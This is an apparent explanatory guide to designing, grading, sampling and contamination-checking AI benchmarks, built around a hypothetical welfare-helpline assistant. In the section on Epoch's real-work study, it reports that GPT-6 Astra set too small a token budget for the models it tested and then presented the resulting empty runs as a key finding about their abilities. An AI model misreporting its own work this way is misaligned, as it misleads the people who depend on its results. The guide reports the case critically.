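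T-Tech used the benchmark to develop its own model, which scored 69.6, while a model about seven times larger scored 65.8. Some of the smaller model's training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, although the team removed near copies of test items. The result supports the company's decision to use the smaller model for these requests. It is weaker evidence that the smaller model is better in general, because the larger one was not trained on T-Tech's tasks.

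FLAME does not need company records or expert authors. An expert chooses textbooks and checks a list of topics based on their chapters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then works out a step-by-step solution before writing the question. In the widow's case, the steps would be that she is over 40, that her household earns less than 10,000 rupees, and that she therefore qualifies. Claude Opus 4.6 checks every step and all the answer options, both correct and wrong. The models repair or discard faulty questions, and a final filter removes near-duplicates.

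The 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance cost $515, or about 28 cents each. The best of 12 models answered 72% correctly in machine learning, 68% in corporate finance and 50% in personal finance. The questions cover the textbooks' topics very evenly, so a developer can see where a model is weak. But people may not need every chapter equally often, and multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can write a useful explanation. The department could generate questions from its rule book this way, but it would still need real messages to test how the assistant handles confused ones.

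### Checking an automatic grader

Expert grading is too expensive for most routine testing, so many benchmarks use a model as the grader. To validate a model grader, the benchmark's developers have experts grade a sample of responses without seeing the model's grades, then compare the two sets of grades. The sample should include responses of every quality and from every system under test.

Suppose that benefits officers and an automatic grader each judge 200 responses from the helpline assistant:

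| | Officers: right | Officers: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 152 | 8 |
| Grader: wrong | 8 | 32 |

They agree on 184 responses, or 92%. This looks better than it is, since a grader that called every response right would agree with the officers 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The officers and the grader each mark 80% of responses as correct, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.75. The grader that marks every response as correct has a kappa of 0.

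The two kinds of error also affect comparisons. This grader accepts 95% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, so

reported score = 0.95 × a + 0.20 × (1 − a)

where a is the true accuracy. A version with 90% accuracy would score 87.5%, and one with 70% would score 72.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. The department should also read the eight wrong responses that the grader accepted. If most of them tell qualifying people that they do not qualify, the grader is unsuitable for its main purpose, however high the kappa.

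T-Tech's experience suggests matching the judging method to the task. At first, a judge model compared two responses side by side for every kind of request, and its agreement with experts (kappa) was 0.62. Tsymboi and colleagues then gave it reference answers for classification and information extraction, which have right answers, and a separate checklist for each open-ended request. Kappa rose to 0.88 on tasks with reference answers and 0.72 on open-ended ones, for an average of 0.85. Another model wrote the reference answers, and people checked them. They accepted 97.7% of the classification answers unchanged but only 85.2% of those for information extraction, so skipping this check would have been risky.

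Agreement among experts sets a practical limit on how closely an automatic grader can match them. In GDPval, pairs of human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an experimental automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. A grader this close to the limit can still have a consistent preference, for example for longer documents. Averaging over many tasks reduces random disagreement but not this preference. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the automatic grader a full substitute for experts.

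A grader should also give the same verdict each time it grades the same item. When Grynets and colleagues repeated a test at EPAM, their judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of items, even with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They recommend looking for faults in the measurement before blaming the system. They also use judge models only for criteria that a program cannot check, and advise choosing a judge from a different family than the models it compares, because judges tend to favor their own output.

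When a task's output can be run as a program, running it is usually the better test. EPAM had a system that translated Oracle database code for use in another database product. The team checked 216 translated units against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. The system had reported more favorable results.

### Finding and correcting wrong keys

MMLU-Redux, the best-known audit of answer keys, found errors in 6.5% of the MMLU questions it examined. Islam and colleagues cite this figure along with a 5% error rate for GSM8K. To check their own benchmarks, they had experts independently solve a random sample of about 10% of the questions. The experts found three wrong answer keys among 100 machine learning questions, and none among the 80 questions in corporate finance or the 22 in personal finance.

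Islam and colleagues conclude that their error rate is significantly lower than in the older benchmarks. For machine learning, the sample is too small to show this. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%, which includes both older figures. For personal finance, a true rate of 10% would produce no errors in 22 questions about one time in ten. Only the corporate finance result clearly indicates a rate below 5%. Checking also took the most time, with the experts needing 118 hours for 290 questions.

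The 290 questions included a second sample, made up of 88 that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered incorrectly. Like Land and Bikel, the team used strong models' failures to find answer keys that might be wrong. Two of the 88 keys were wrong. But the same two models had written and checked the benchmark, so this search would miss any mistake that both of them made. Using a model from another developer would have been better.

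An audit should combine random and targeted checks. Suppose the assistant's answers conflict with the key on 90 of the helpline's 600 items. Officers review all 90 and find 12 wrong keys. They also review a random 100 of the other 510 items and find one more wrong key, which suggests about five among the 510. That makes an estimated 17 wrong keys, or 2.8% of the test, though the estimate for the 510 is rough because it is based on a single error.

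If the officers had looked only at the 90 conflicts, their corrections would have favored the assistant, as the review of PHYBench favored GPT-5.6-Sol. The random sample reveals this bias, and a larger sample would let the department adjust for it.

Two experts should agree on each correction before anyone changes the answer key. The department should then give the test a new version number, rescore every system's saved responses and report the old and new scores together. It should remove questions that remain ambiguous.

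### What to document

A benchmark's documentation should let other people decide whether its scores support a particular use. It should start with the claim the benchmark is meant to support, the definition of the ability being tested, and the parts of that ability left out. For each item, it should record the source, the date, and who wrote and checked it, in a form that protects those people's privacy. It should also report the results of the pilot, the human comparison, and the checks on the grader and answer keys, including how many responses the experts examined and how often they disagreed.

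Each result needs a record of the exact model version, prompts, settings, tools, grader version and number of attempts. EPAM's test system stores a digital fingerprint of each test plan and blocks comparisons between results from different conditions. This prevents the common mistake of comparing last month's score with this month's after the prompt has changed.

Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's license, version, files and fields in machine-readable form, so that software can load the data correctly. A benchmark can have valid metadata and still be a poor test. A benchmark card is a short, structured summary for human readers of the benchmark's purpose, data, scoring method and limitations. Bean and colleagues recommend adding their construct validity checklist as an appendix and explaining every point the builders skipped.

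The department should state on the helpline's card the date of the benefit rules used for the answer keys. If the income limit for widows' pensions later falls to 8,000 rupees, the right answer to the widow's question changes from "yes" to "no", and the test needs a new version.

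## Making a test set represent real use

Even if all 600 of the department's questions have correct keys and clear rubrics, the score could still be misleading if the questions differ from those people send to the helpline. A test set is representative of a target population when a model's score on the set is a good estimate of its score over the whole population. The same questions may represent one population and not another, so calling a test set representative means little without naming the population.

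Suppose that the assistant answers 90% of English questions correctly and 60% of Hindi ones. On a test that is 80% English, it scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Of the people who ask the helpline whether they qualify for a benefit, 70% write in Hindi. On their questions, the assistant's accuracy is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

Hindi makes up 75% of the helpline's conversations, so the same rates average 67.5% across all of them. The 84% is a correct average, but for a mix of questions the helpline never receives. Adding thousands of test items in the same proportions would leave the score at 84%, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct the mix.

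### Choosing the population and listing its uses

Builders of broad benchmarks disagree about which uses to include. GDPval starts from the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, consider this a mistake for anyone tracking the most capable models, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in fields where such models are most valuable. Their benchmark covers 11 of these fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. This may indicate how well models handle chip design, but a welfare department has no reason to expect a similar score on its own questions.

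Humanity's Last Exam is a poor match for the helpline too. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) concludes that the exam is almost no help in choosing a model for writing or customer service.

Comparing a test with an independent list of uses can show what the test leaves out. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a US classification of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. The benchmarks cover 924 of the tasks, or about 5%, and only 208 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Coverage is much better in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) than among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor counted only public benchmarks that test models on carrying out tasks and that leading models have not yet mastered, so a count of all existing tests would find fewer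 gaps.

The department can make its own list of uses from a month of old messages and the officers' experience. For each message, an officer could note the language and script, the benefit, what the person wants (a decision on eligibility, a list of documents, news of a late payment) and whether the message contains enough facts to answer it. The officers should add uses missing from the records, since people who couldn't reach the helpline left no messages.

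### Strata, sampling and weights

A stratum is a part of the population that the evaluator samples separately. Strata are most useful when accuracy is likely to differ between them, but there should be few of them. Three combinations of language and script, four purposes and two levels of completeness would make 24 strata, with only 25 of the 600 items in each.

The department should draw messages at random within each stratum, because officers who pick examples by hand tend to choose clear ones. Officers then remove personal details from each message and write the answer key. Some messages lack a fact that the rule requires, such as the household's income. These should stay in the test because people do send them, and the answer key should require the assistant to ask for the missing fact.

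The overall score is a weighted average:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃

where each w is a stratum's share of the population and each a is the accuracy measured in it. Suppose that English items are quicker to write, so the officers produce 300 of them, along with 200 in Devanagari and 100 in Hindi with Latin letters. The assistant gets 90%, 64% and 49% of them right. The plain average over the 600 items is 74.5%. With the helpline's real shares as weights, it is

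0.25 × 90% + 0.55 × 64% + 0.20 × 49% = 67.5%

T-Tech deliberately took proportionally fewer examples from common templates. It could correct its benchmark in the same way, by counting an example from a template with 10,000 requests ten times as much in the average as one from a template with 100.

Weighting corrects only for differences the evaluator has recorded. If half of the real English messages are incomplete and all the English test items are complete, weighting by language still leaves the English score too high. Weighting also cannot make up for a stratum with no test items.

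A frequency-weighted score also measures only how often the assistant is right. The department worries most about the assistant wrongly telling people that they do not qualify, but this error could arise in what may be a small share of conversations. Those conversations deserve their own stratum, with more items than their frequency would justify and a separately reported score.

### Standard errors

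Even a perfectly random sample gives a slightly different score each time. For n independent items and a score of p, the standard error, which measures this variation, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If the department drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the accuracy over the whole population. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

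The margin helps determine how to divide 600 items among the strata. The table compares an equal split with one proportional to each stratum's share of conversations.

| | Accuracy | Margin with 200 items each | Margin with proportional numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 64% | ±6.7 | ±5.2 (330 items) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 49% | ±6.9 | ±8.9 (120 items) |
| English | 90% | ±4.2 | ±4.8 (150 items) |
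| Weighted total | 67.5% | ±4.0 | ±3.6 |

Equal numbers give a clearer view of Hindi in Latin letters, where the assistant does worst, but make the total 0.4 points less precise than proportional numbers would. A department that might withhold the assistant in one language needs the separate figures more than the extra precision.

These margins assume that items are independent. The officers also wrote variants, such as the widow's question with a different income, and a model that misunderstands one of them may well misunderstand the rest. If items come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

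1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If 500 test items come in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the variance of the average score is 1.6 times what it would be for independent items, and the margin of error rises from 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) allows for such groups in a Google benchmark of 544 simple questions, arranged in 136 "families" of four closely related prompts. Its confidence intervals come from repeatedly drawing whole families at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20. By the formula above, the 544 questions carry about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones.

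Comparing two versions of the assistant requires a separate calculation of the margin of error. If the new version scores 80% on 500 items and the old one 77%, treating the scores as independent gives a margin of 5.1 points on the difference. But both versions answered the same items, so the evaluator can count the items on which they disagree. If the new version alone is right on 40 items and the old one alone on 25, the margin shrinks to 3.1 points. The three-point gain is slightly smaller than that, so it could still be due to chance.

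### Repeated runs

Models can answer the same question differently each time, which adds a second source of variation. With r runs of each item,

variance of the score = (B + W / r) / n

where B reflects how much the chance of a right answer differs between items, and W how much the result varies between runs of the same item. More runs reduce only the second part. Take 500 items, a score of 80%, B = 0.12 and W = 0.04. One run gives the usual margin of 3.5 points, five runs give 3.1, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.0. An evaluator who treated the five runs as 2,500 separate items would report 1.6 and be far too confident.

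Repeated runs also show whether a system fails on the same questions each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that, of two systems with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same 20 questions out of 100 while the other fails a different 20 each time. The department could pass the first system's 20 questions to an officer, but it could not do that with the second, because nobody knows in advance which questions it will fail. The Princeton researchers run each task five times to tell such systems apart.

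### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been included, of which the benchmark's questions are a sample.

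For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, because those questions are all that matters. Only the variation between runs remains, so B drops out of the formula. The example above then gives these margins:

| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±1.8 points | ±0.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±3.5 points | ±3.1 points |

Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to say which would do better on similar questions. Someone choosing a model almost always wants to know how it would do on similar questions, so generalized accuracy, with its wider margin of error, is usually the right measure.

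Keller and colleagues propose estimating it with a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the language model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. It is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed unknown number and the difficulties as random draws, typically from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. A language model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, 60% on one with d = 1 and 92% on one with d = −1. Averaging over the whole distribution gives the generalized accuracy. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, it is about 76%.

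The team tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which would be a poor description of a benchmark that combined very easy and very hard questions with few in between. According to NIST's own summary, *New Report*, the method offers some ways to check such assumptions.

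GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were estimated to be especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. A builder who stratifies by those labels may therefore gain little precision.

The models tested averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently across runs, but their scores varied more between questions. The table task therefore has the larger B and would benefit more from new questions, while "Formal Fallacies" has the larger W and would benefit more from extra runs.

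None of this corrects a test with the wrong mix of questions, because generalized accuracy refers to questions like those in the benchmark. For the helpline test that is 80% English, generalized accuracy is still 84%, however well the evaluator calculates the margin of error.

### Items selected because models fail them

Many builders, like those of IndQA, keep only the questions that current models get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions, and the organizers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly at the time (University of Sydney, 2026). This filtering is largely why models that scored above 90% on popular tests did so badly on it at first.

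Suppose, for example, that models A and B always answer the same 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and answer each of the other 200 correctly half the time, at random. Both models have an accuracy of 90%. A builder runs model A once and keeps only the roughly 100 questions that it gets wrong. When both models take this new test, each scores about 50%. If the builder reuses A's original responses instead of running it again, A scores 0% while B still scores about 50%.

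Running A again helps only because its failures in this example are random. Suppose instead that each model always fails its own fixed set of 100 questions, with no overlap between the two sets. The new test then contains only the questions A always fails, so A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although they are equally accurate on the original 1,000.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 keys are wrong, so the grader marks correct answers to those questions as failures. A model that answers 90% of the other 980 correctly fails 98 of them. The builder then keeps 118 questions, and 17% of them have a wrong key, compared with 2% before. This may help explain the bad reference answers that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found in Humanity's Last Exam, although such difficult questions may have had many errors from the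 start.

Humanity's First Exam used a similar filter on much easier material. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models (seven for the later variants) failed it at least once in four attempts. They then had four people try the original prompt of each family and dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded. An audit of the remaining 251 families removed 115, or 46%, for faults such as ambiguity, wrong answers and problems with the grader. Builders who select prompts that models fail should expect to do a lot of this checking.

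The human results show selection in the opposite direction. People answered 80.3% of the 315 original prompts correctly, but 90.8% of the 136 that the builders kept. Part of this rise is automatic, because the builders used the same human answers to choose the prompts and to calculate the score.

Choosing questions because models failed them is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses or track progress on hard questions. To estimate accuracy in real use, the department needs a random sample that includes the easy questions. It can also keep a set of failures for the contractor to work on, and report the two scores separately.

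### Consistency on simple questions

Typical tasks in Humanity's First Exam include counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them and naming the color of certain letters in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a whole family of prompts, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

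The consistency measure is strict. Each model answered every prompt six times. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that four responses drawn from the six would all be right, then multiplied the probabilities for the four prompts in the family. If five of the six responses to a prompt are right, the probability is one third, so a single mistake in a family's 24 responses cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%. The measure therefore magnifies small differences in accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

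If every attempt had the same independent 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. The consistent failures are easier for someone deploying a model to manage, because testing can find those prompts in advance.

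Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the prompts to expose weaknesses, so the 85.8% does not estimate how reliably models handle everyday simple requests. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were complete, so the filter did not use their mistakes, but newer models may share weaknesses with their predecessors. No human figure is comparable to the 85.8%, because each person saw only one prompt from each family and answered it once.

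Images appear in 79 of the 136 families, and errors of visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on consistency in text-only families and 64% to 89% in families with images. The text-only results are the relevant ones for a helpline assistant that only exchanges text messages. But even these come from puzzles and word tasks, so the department would learn more by putting its own questions to the assistant several times in slightly different words.

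### Translated and locally written questions

Builders often produce a multilingual test by translating an English one. The best-known example, Global-MMLU (2024), offers MMLU's questions in 42 languages, with labels for questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture. Translation gives every language the same questions, so a difference in scores mostly reflects the language and the quality of the translation. But it also keeps the original subjects, so a Hindi version can include questions about American law that are no more useful to someone in Lucknow than they were in English.

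Keller and colleagues included a smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, in their 2026 evaluation of 22 models. They used the mixed model to compare languages by how much results varied between questions and how inconsistently models answered the same question. An average score per language would hide these differences, as it did for the two reasoning tasks. But even the best estimate applies only to translated exam questions.

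Locally written questions are closer than translated ones to what people ask. A widow asking about a pension scheme may write "pension" in Latin letters in the middle of a Hindi sentence, misspell the scheme's name and describe a household that includes her husband's brothers. A translator working from an officer's tidy English question would produce none of this. But locally written questions differ between languages, as in IndQA, so a lower score in Hindi could mean that the Hindi questions are harder.

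The department can separate the two effects by translating in both directions. It takes one set of questions from English messages and another from Hindi messages, and tests each set in both languages. Suppose that the results are as follows:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from English messages | 90% | 80% |
| Questions from Hindi messages | 78% | 60% |

A test translated from English would have put accuracy in Hindi at 80%, but accuracy was only 60% on the questions that Hindi speakers actually asked. Even in English, the assistant was 12 points less accurate on these questions than on English speakers' questions, perhaps because they concern different benefits or leave out more details. Asking them in Hindi lowered accuracy by another 18 points. The contractor could address the first gap by covering those benefits better, and the second by using a model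 that is stronger in Hindi. Only the 90% on English speakers' questions in English and the 60% on Hindi speakers' questions in Hindi should be used to estimate accuracy in real use.

Officers who speak the language should check the translations. If a literal translation of "household income" reads to most people as one person's wages, the right answer changes, and the model would be marked wrong because of a translation error.

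### Benchmark scores and real work

One way to find out whether benchmark scores carry over to real use is to give models real work and grade it as an employer would. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results against the standards Epoch applies to human employees. The top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

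That does not mean the models could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues count anything below 100% as a failed task, since a manager would have sent the work back. The models also missed some of the most important criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that awarded points for running the experiment and writing it up might have scored this work well.

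Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The study also has sampling problems. With so few tasks, one or two can move an average by several points. The tasks all come from a single research organization, and a law firm might get quite different results. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task before the October study, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try and the staff had begun to automate that step. This is another case of selection by failure. It makes sense for a study of what remains to be automated, but it makes the average underestimate how much of Epoch's work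 models can do.

The department could run a similar check before the launch by drawing 50 recent conversations at random, having the assistant reply to them in full, and asking officers to judge each reply as they would a new colleague's. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be 11 points either way. A check this precise could show that a test score of 84% is too high if the true figure is 60%, but it couldn't reliably show which of two versions of the assistant is better if they are only a few points apart.

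## Finding and preventing leaks of test items into training data

Even a test with sound answer keys and the right mix of questions can overstate a model's ability if the model has trained on the questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) describe several ways this happens in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* Web crawlers copy a benchmark's own files, blogs and teaching materials reproduce its questions, and datasets for later training include similar questions with answers. Some developers also add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Benchmarks made from public records, such as SWE-bench, which uses software problems, carry a further risk because the solutions are often public too.

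### Forms of contamination

The widow's question could reach the assistant's training data in different forms:

| Form | What the training data contain | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Her message, copied from a forum without a reply | The wording, but not the answer |
| Question with answer | Her message, the reply "yes" and the list of documents | The answer to this item |
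| Paraphrase or translation | An English question about a widow of 58 with the same income | The answer, although no words match |
| Very similar tasks | Thousands of pension questions with other ages and incomes | How to answer this kind of question |

The pension rules themselves are not contamination, since the assistant has to learn them from somewhere.

Leaked test items can inflate benchmark scores even when they have been reworded. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes models that matched GPT-4's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval after training on rephrased test items.

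Whether training on very similar tasks is a problem depends on what the score is meant to show. If the department only wants to know how well the assistant answers pension questions, the contractor should let it practise on similar ones. But if a developer presents a score on logic puzzles as evidence of general reasoning, training on thousands of similar puzzles weakens that evidence.

### Searching the training corpus

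Anyone with access to the corpus can look for test items directly. The usual method searches for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters:

1. Convert the test items and the corpus to lower case and remove punctuation, so that formatting does not hide a match.
2. Cut each item into overlapping n-grams. A 20-word question contains 13 eight-word n-grams: words 1–8, words 2–9 and so on.
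3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the corpus.
4. Calculate the share found. If 6 of the 13 are in the corpus, the overlap is 46%.
5. Flag the item if the share exceeds a threshold, and check whether the answer appears in the same document.

Developers look for matches of different lengths. GPT-3's developers used 13-grams, GPT-4's used strings of 50 characters, and Llama 3's used runs of eight tokens. These methods miss paraphrases and translations because they only detect the original wording, and short n-grams also cause false alarms on stock phrases and quotations. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that for three flagged datasets, every overlap the team inspected contained the source passage but not the questions and answers.

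Embedding search can find reworded copies of test items. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, so texts with similar content have similar lists. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embedding search on the training data of Olmo 3, which are public. They embedded all of the later training data and 1% of the pretraining data, which took two days on eight processors. For each test item, they then selected the closest training examples and had a language model judge whether solving each example would be enough to solve the test item.

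They found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The search relies on duplicates having similar embeddings, so it misses any that fall below the cutoff. The judge missed 30% of the CodeForces examples that people had labelled as containing the test problem, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 non-duplicates would almost always produce at least one false alarm, so the team had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. False alarms have little effect on the MBPP result, because 40% of the close matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

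One MBPP duplicate is an ordinary function for flattening a nested list. Code like this is so common that finding it in a corpus is as much a sign that MBPP's tasks are routine as it is a sign of a leak.

### Correcting a score for overlap

Suppose that a search finds copies of 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. The model answers 90% of those 200 correctly and 70% of the other 800, so its score is

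0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

The 70% score on the unleaked items is the clean score for the whole test only if the leaked and unleaked items are equally hard. If the 200 leaked items are easy and a model that had never seen them would get 85% right, the clean score is 73%, and the leak added one point. If they are hard and such a model would get only 60% right, the clean score is 68%, and the leak added six points.

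Widely copied questions may well be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates than hard ones. An evaluator can check whether difficulty explains a score gap by running a model that finished training before the benchmark came out. If that model gets 65% on the 200 items and 50% on the rest, difficulty probably explains 15 points of the new model's 20-point gap. The remaining five points apply to only a fifth of the items, so they account for one point of the total score.

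The share of test items that overlap with training data is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. A quarter of GPT-3's benchmarks had potential overlap of more than 50%, yet most scores hardly changed on the clean items. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found higher accuracy on overlapping items in ARC and HellaSwag, but little difference in MMLU. Llama 3's developers estimated that overlap raised its HellaSwag score by up to 14 points.

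### Tests that use output probabilities

Outside evaluators rarely have access to the training corpus, but they can get token probabilities from some models. Membership tests use these probabilities to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. Min-K%, for example, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in the text, such as the lowest 20%. The assumption is that training on a text makes even its least likely tokens more predictable. Formulaic text can be wrongly flagged because its tokens are predictable even without training on it. A text that appeared once among trillions of tokens may have no measurable effect on the probabilities. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, found that tests of this type can do no better than random guessing on pretraining data.

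Dataset inference combines weak evidence of training from many items. It compares the suspect items with a reference set that the model has not seen and tests whether the evidence is stronger for the suspect items. The two sets must be alike in every other way, because a difference in style or difficulty could otherwise look like evidence of training.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, used 25 models to try three methods of testing whether whole datasets had leaked into training data. In one experiment with 2,000 documents per set, about the size of a benchmark, dataset inference with a well-matched reference set was right in 28 of 32 cases. A variant that generates its own reference set was right in only 12, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. The third method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other items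 from the dataset makes it less confident, as can happen if it has memorized them. CoDeC flagged all 32 sets, including the 16 that the models had not trained on. Across all experiments, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases.

The item-order test has a firmer statistical basis. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the fact that a benchmark's files usually list the items in a fixed but arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the files has no reason to prefer that order. The simplest version of the test works like this:

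1. Join the items in their published order and record the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and record the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Calculate p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable under the model than the published order, p is 1/100, meaning a clean model would give a result this extreme only 1% of the time. Oren and colleagues' main version of the test splits the benchmark into about 50 blocks, compares the probability of the published order with the average for shuffled orders in each block, and tests whether the differences are above zero overall. This detects small preferences for the published order with less computation.

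The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the items are in arbitrary order. If they run from easy to hard, or questions about the same passage are grouped together, a model that never trained on the test may also assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones. Builders can prevent this by shuffling the items before publishing them.

In a trial with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the test reliably detected sets of about 1,000 items when the training data contained at least ten copies of the set. It often missed sets with only a few copies, though it sometimes detected sets with just two. It also misses items that leaked one by one or in a different order. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in four public models, but this doesn't rule out these kinds of leak.

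### Tests that need only text

Many commercial models return only text, but they can still be given a completion test, which shows the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it continues with the original wording. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) name the dataset in the prompt and ask the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. They repeat this for ten items and call the dataset contaminated if at least one completion is an exact match or two are nearly exact. The best version of their method agreed with experts' verdicts in 92% to 100% of cases, but nobody could check those verdicts against the training data of the OpenAI models.

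A completion test assumes that a model can only complete a text it has trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, checked this by deleting passages that a model could complete and retraining it from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the retrained model still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates still in the corpus, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Removing partial matches as well cut the figure to about 1%. Completion tests can also miss leaks, because a model may refuse to reproduce a text it has memorized.

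*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents stronger evidence, because no part of the leaked item was in the prompt. The researchers gave four base models a test question after a few solved examples and let them keep writing after the answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, including the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. One reproduced HumanEval problem included the original typo, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 1% of GSM8K.

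Even this test produces false positives and misses real leaks. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can turn one into the other without having seen it, and about 13% to 14% of the dataset appeared to have leaked to each of the four models. ERNIE reproduced almost all of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, a stricter version of the same problems. The test counts only word-for-word matches with the reference solution, so it misses cases where a model has memorized the same problem with a different solution.

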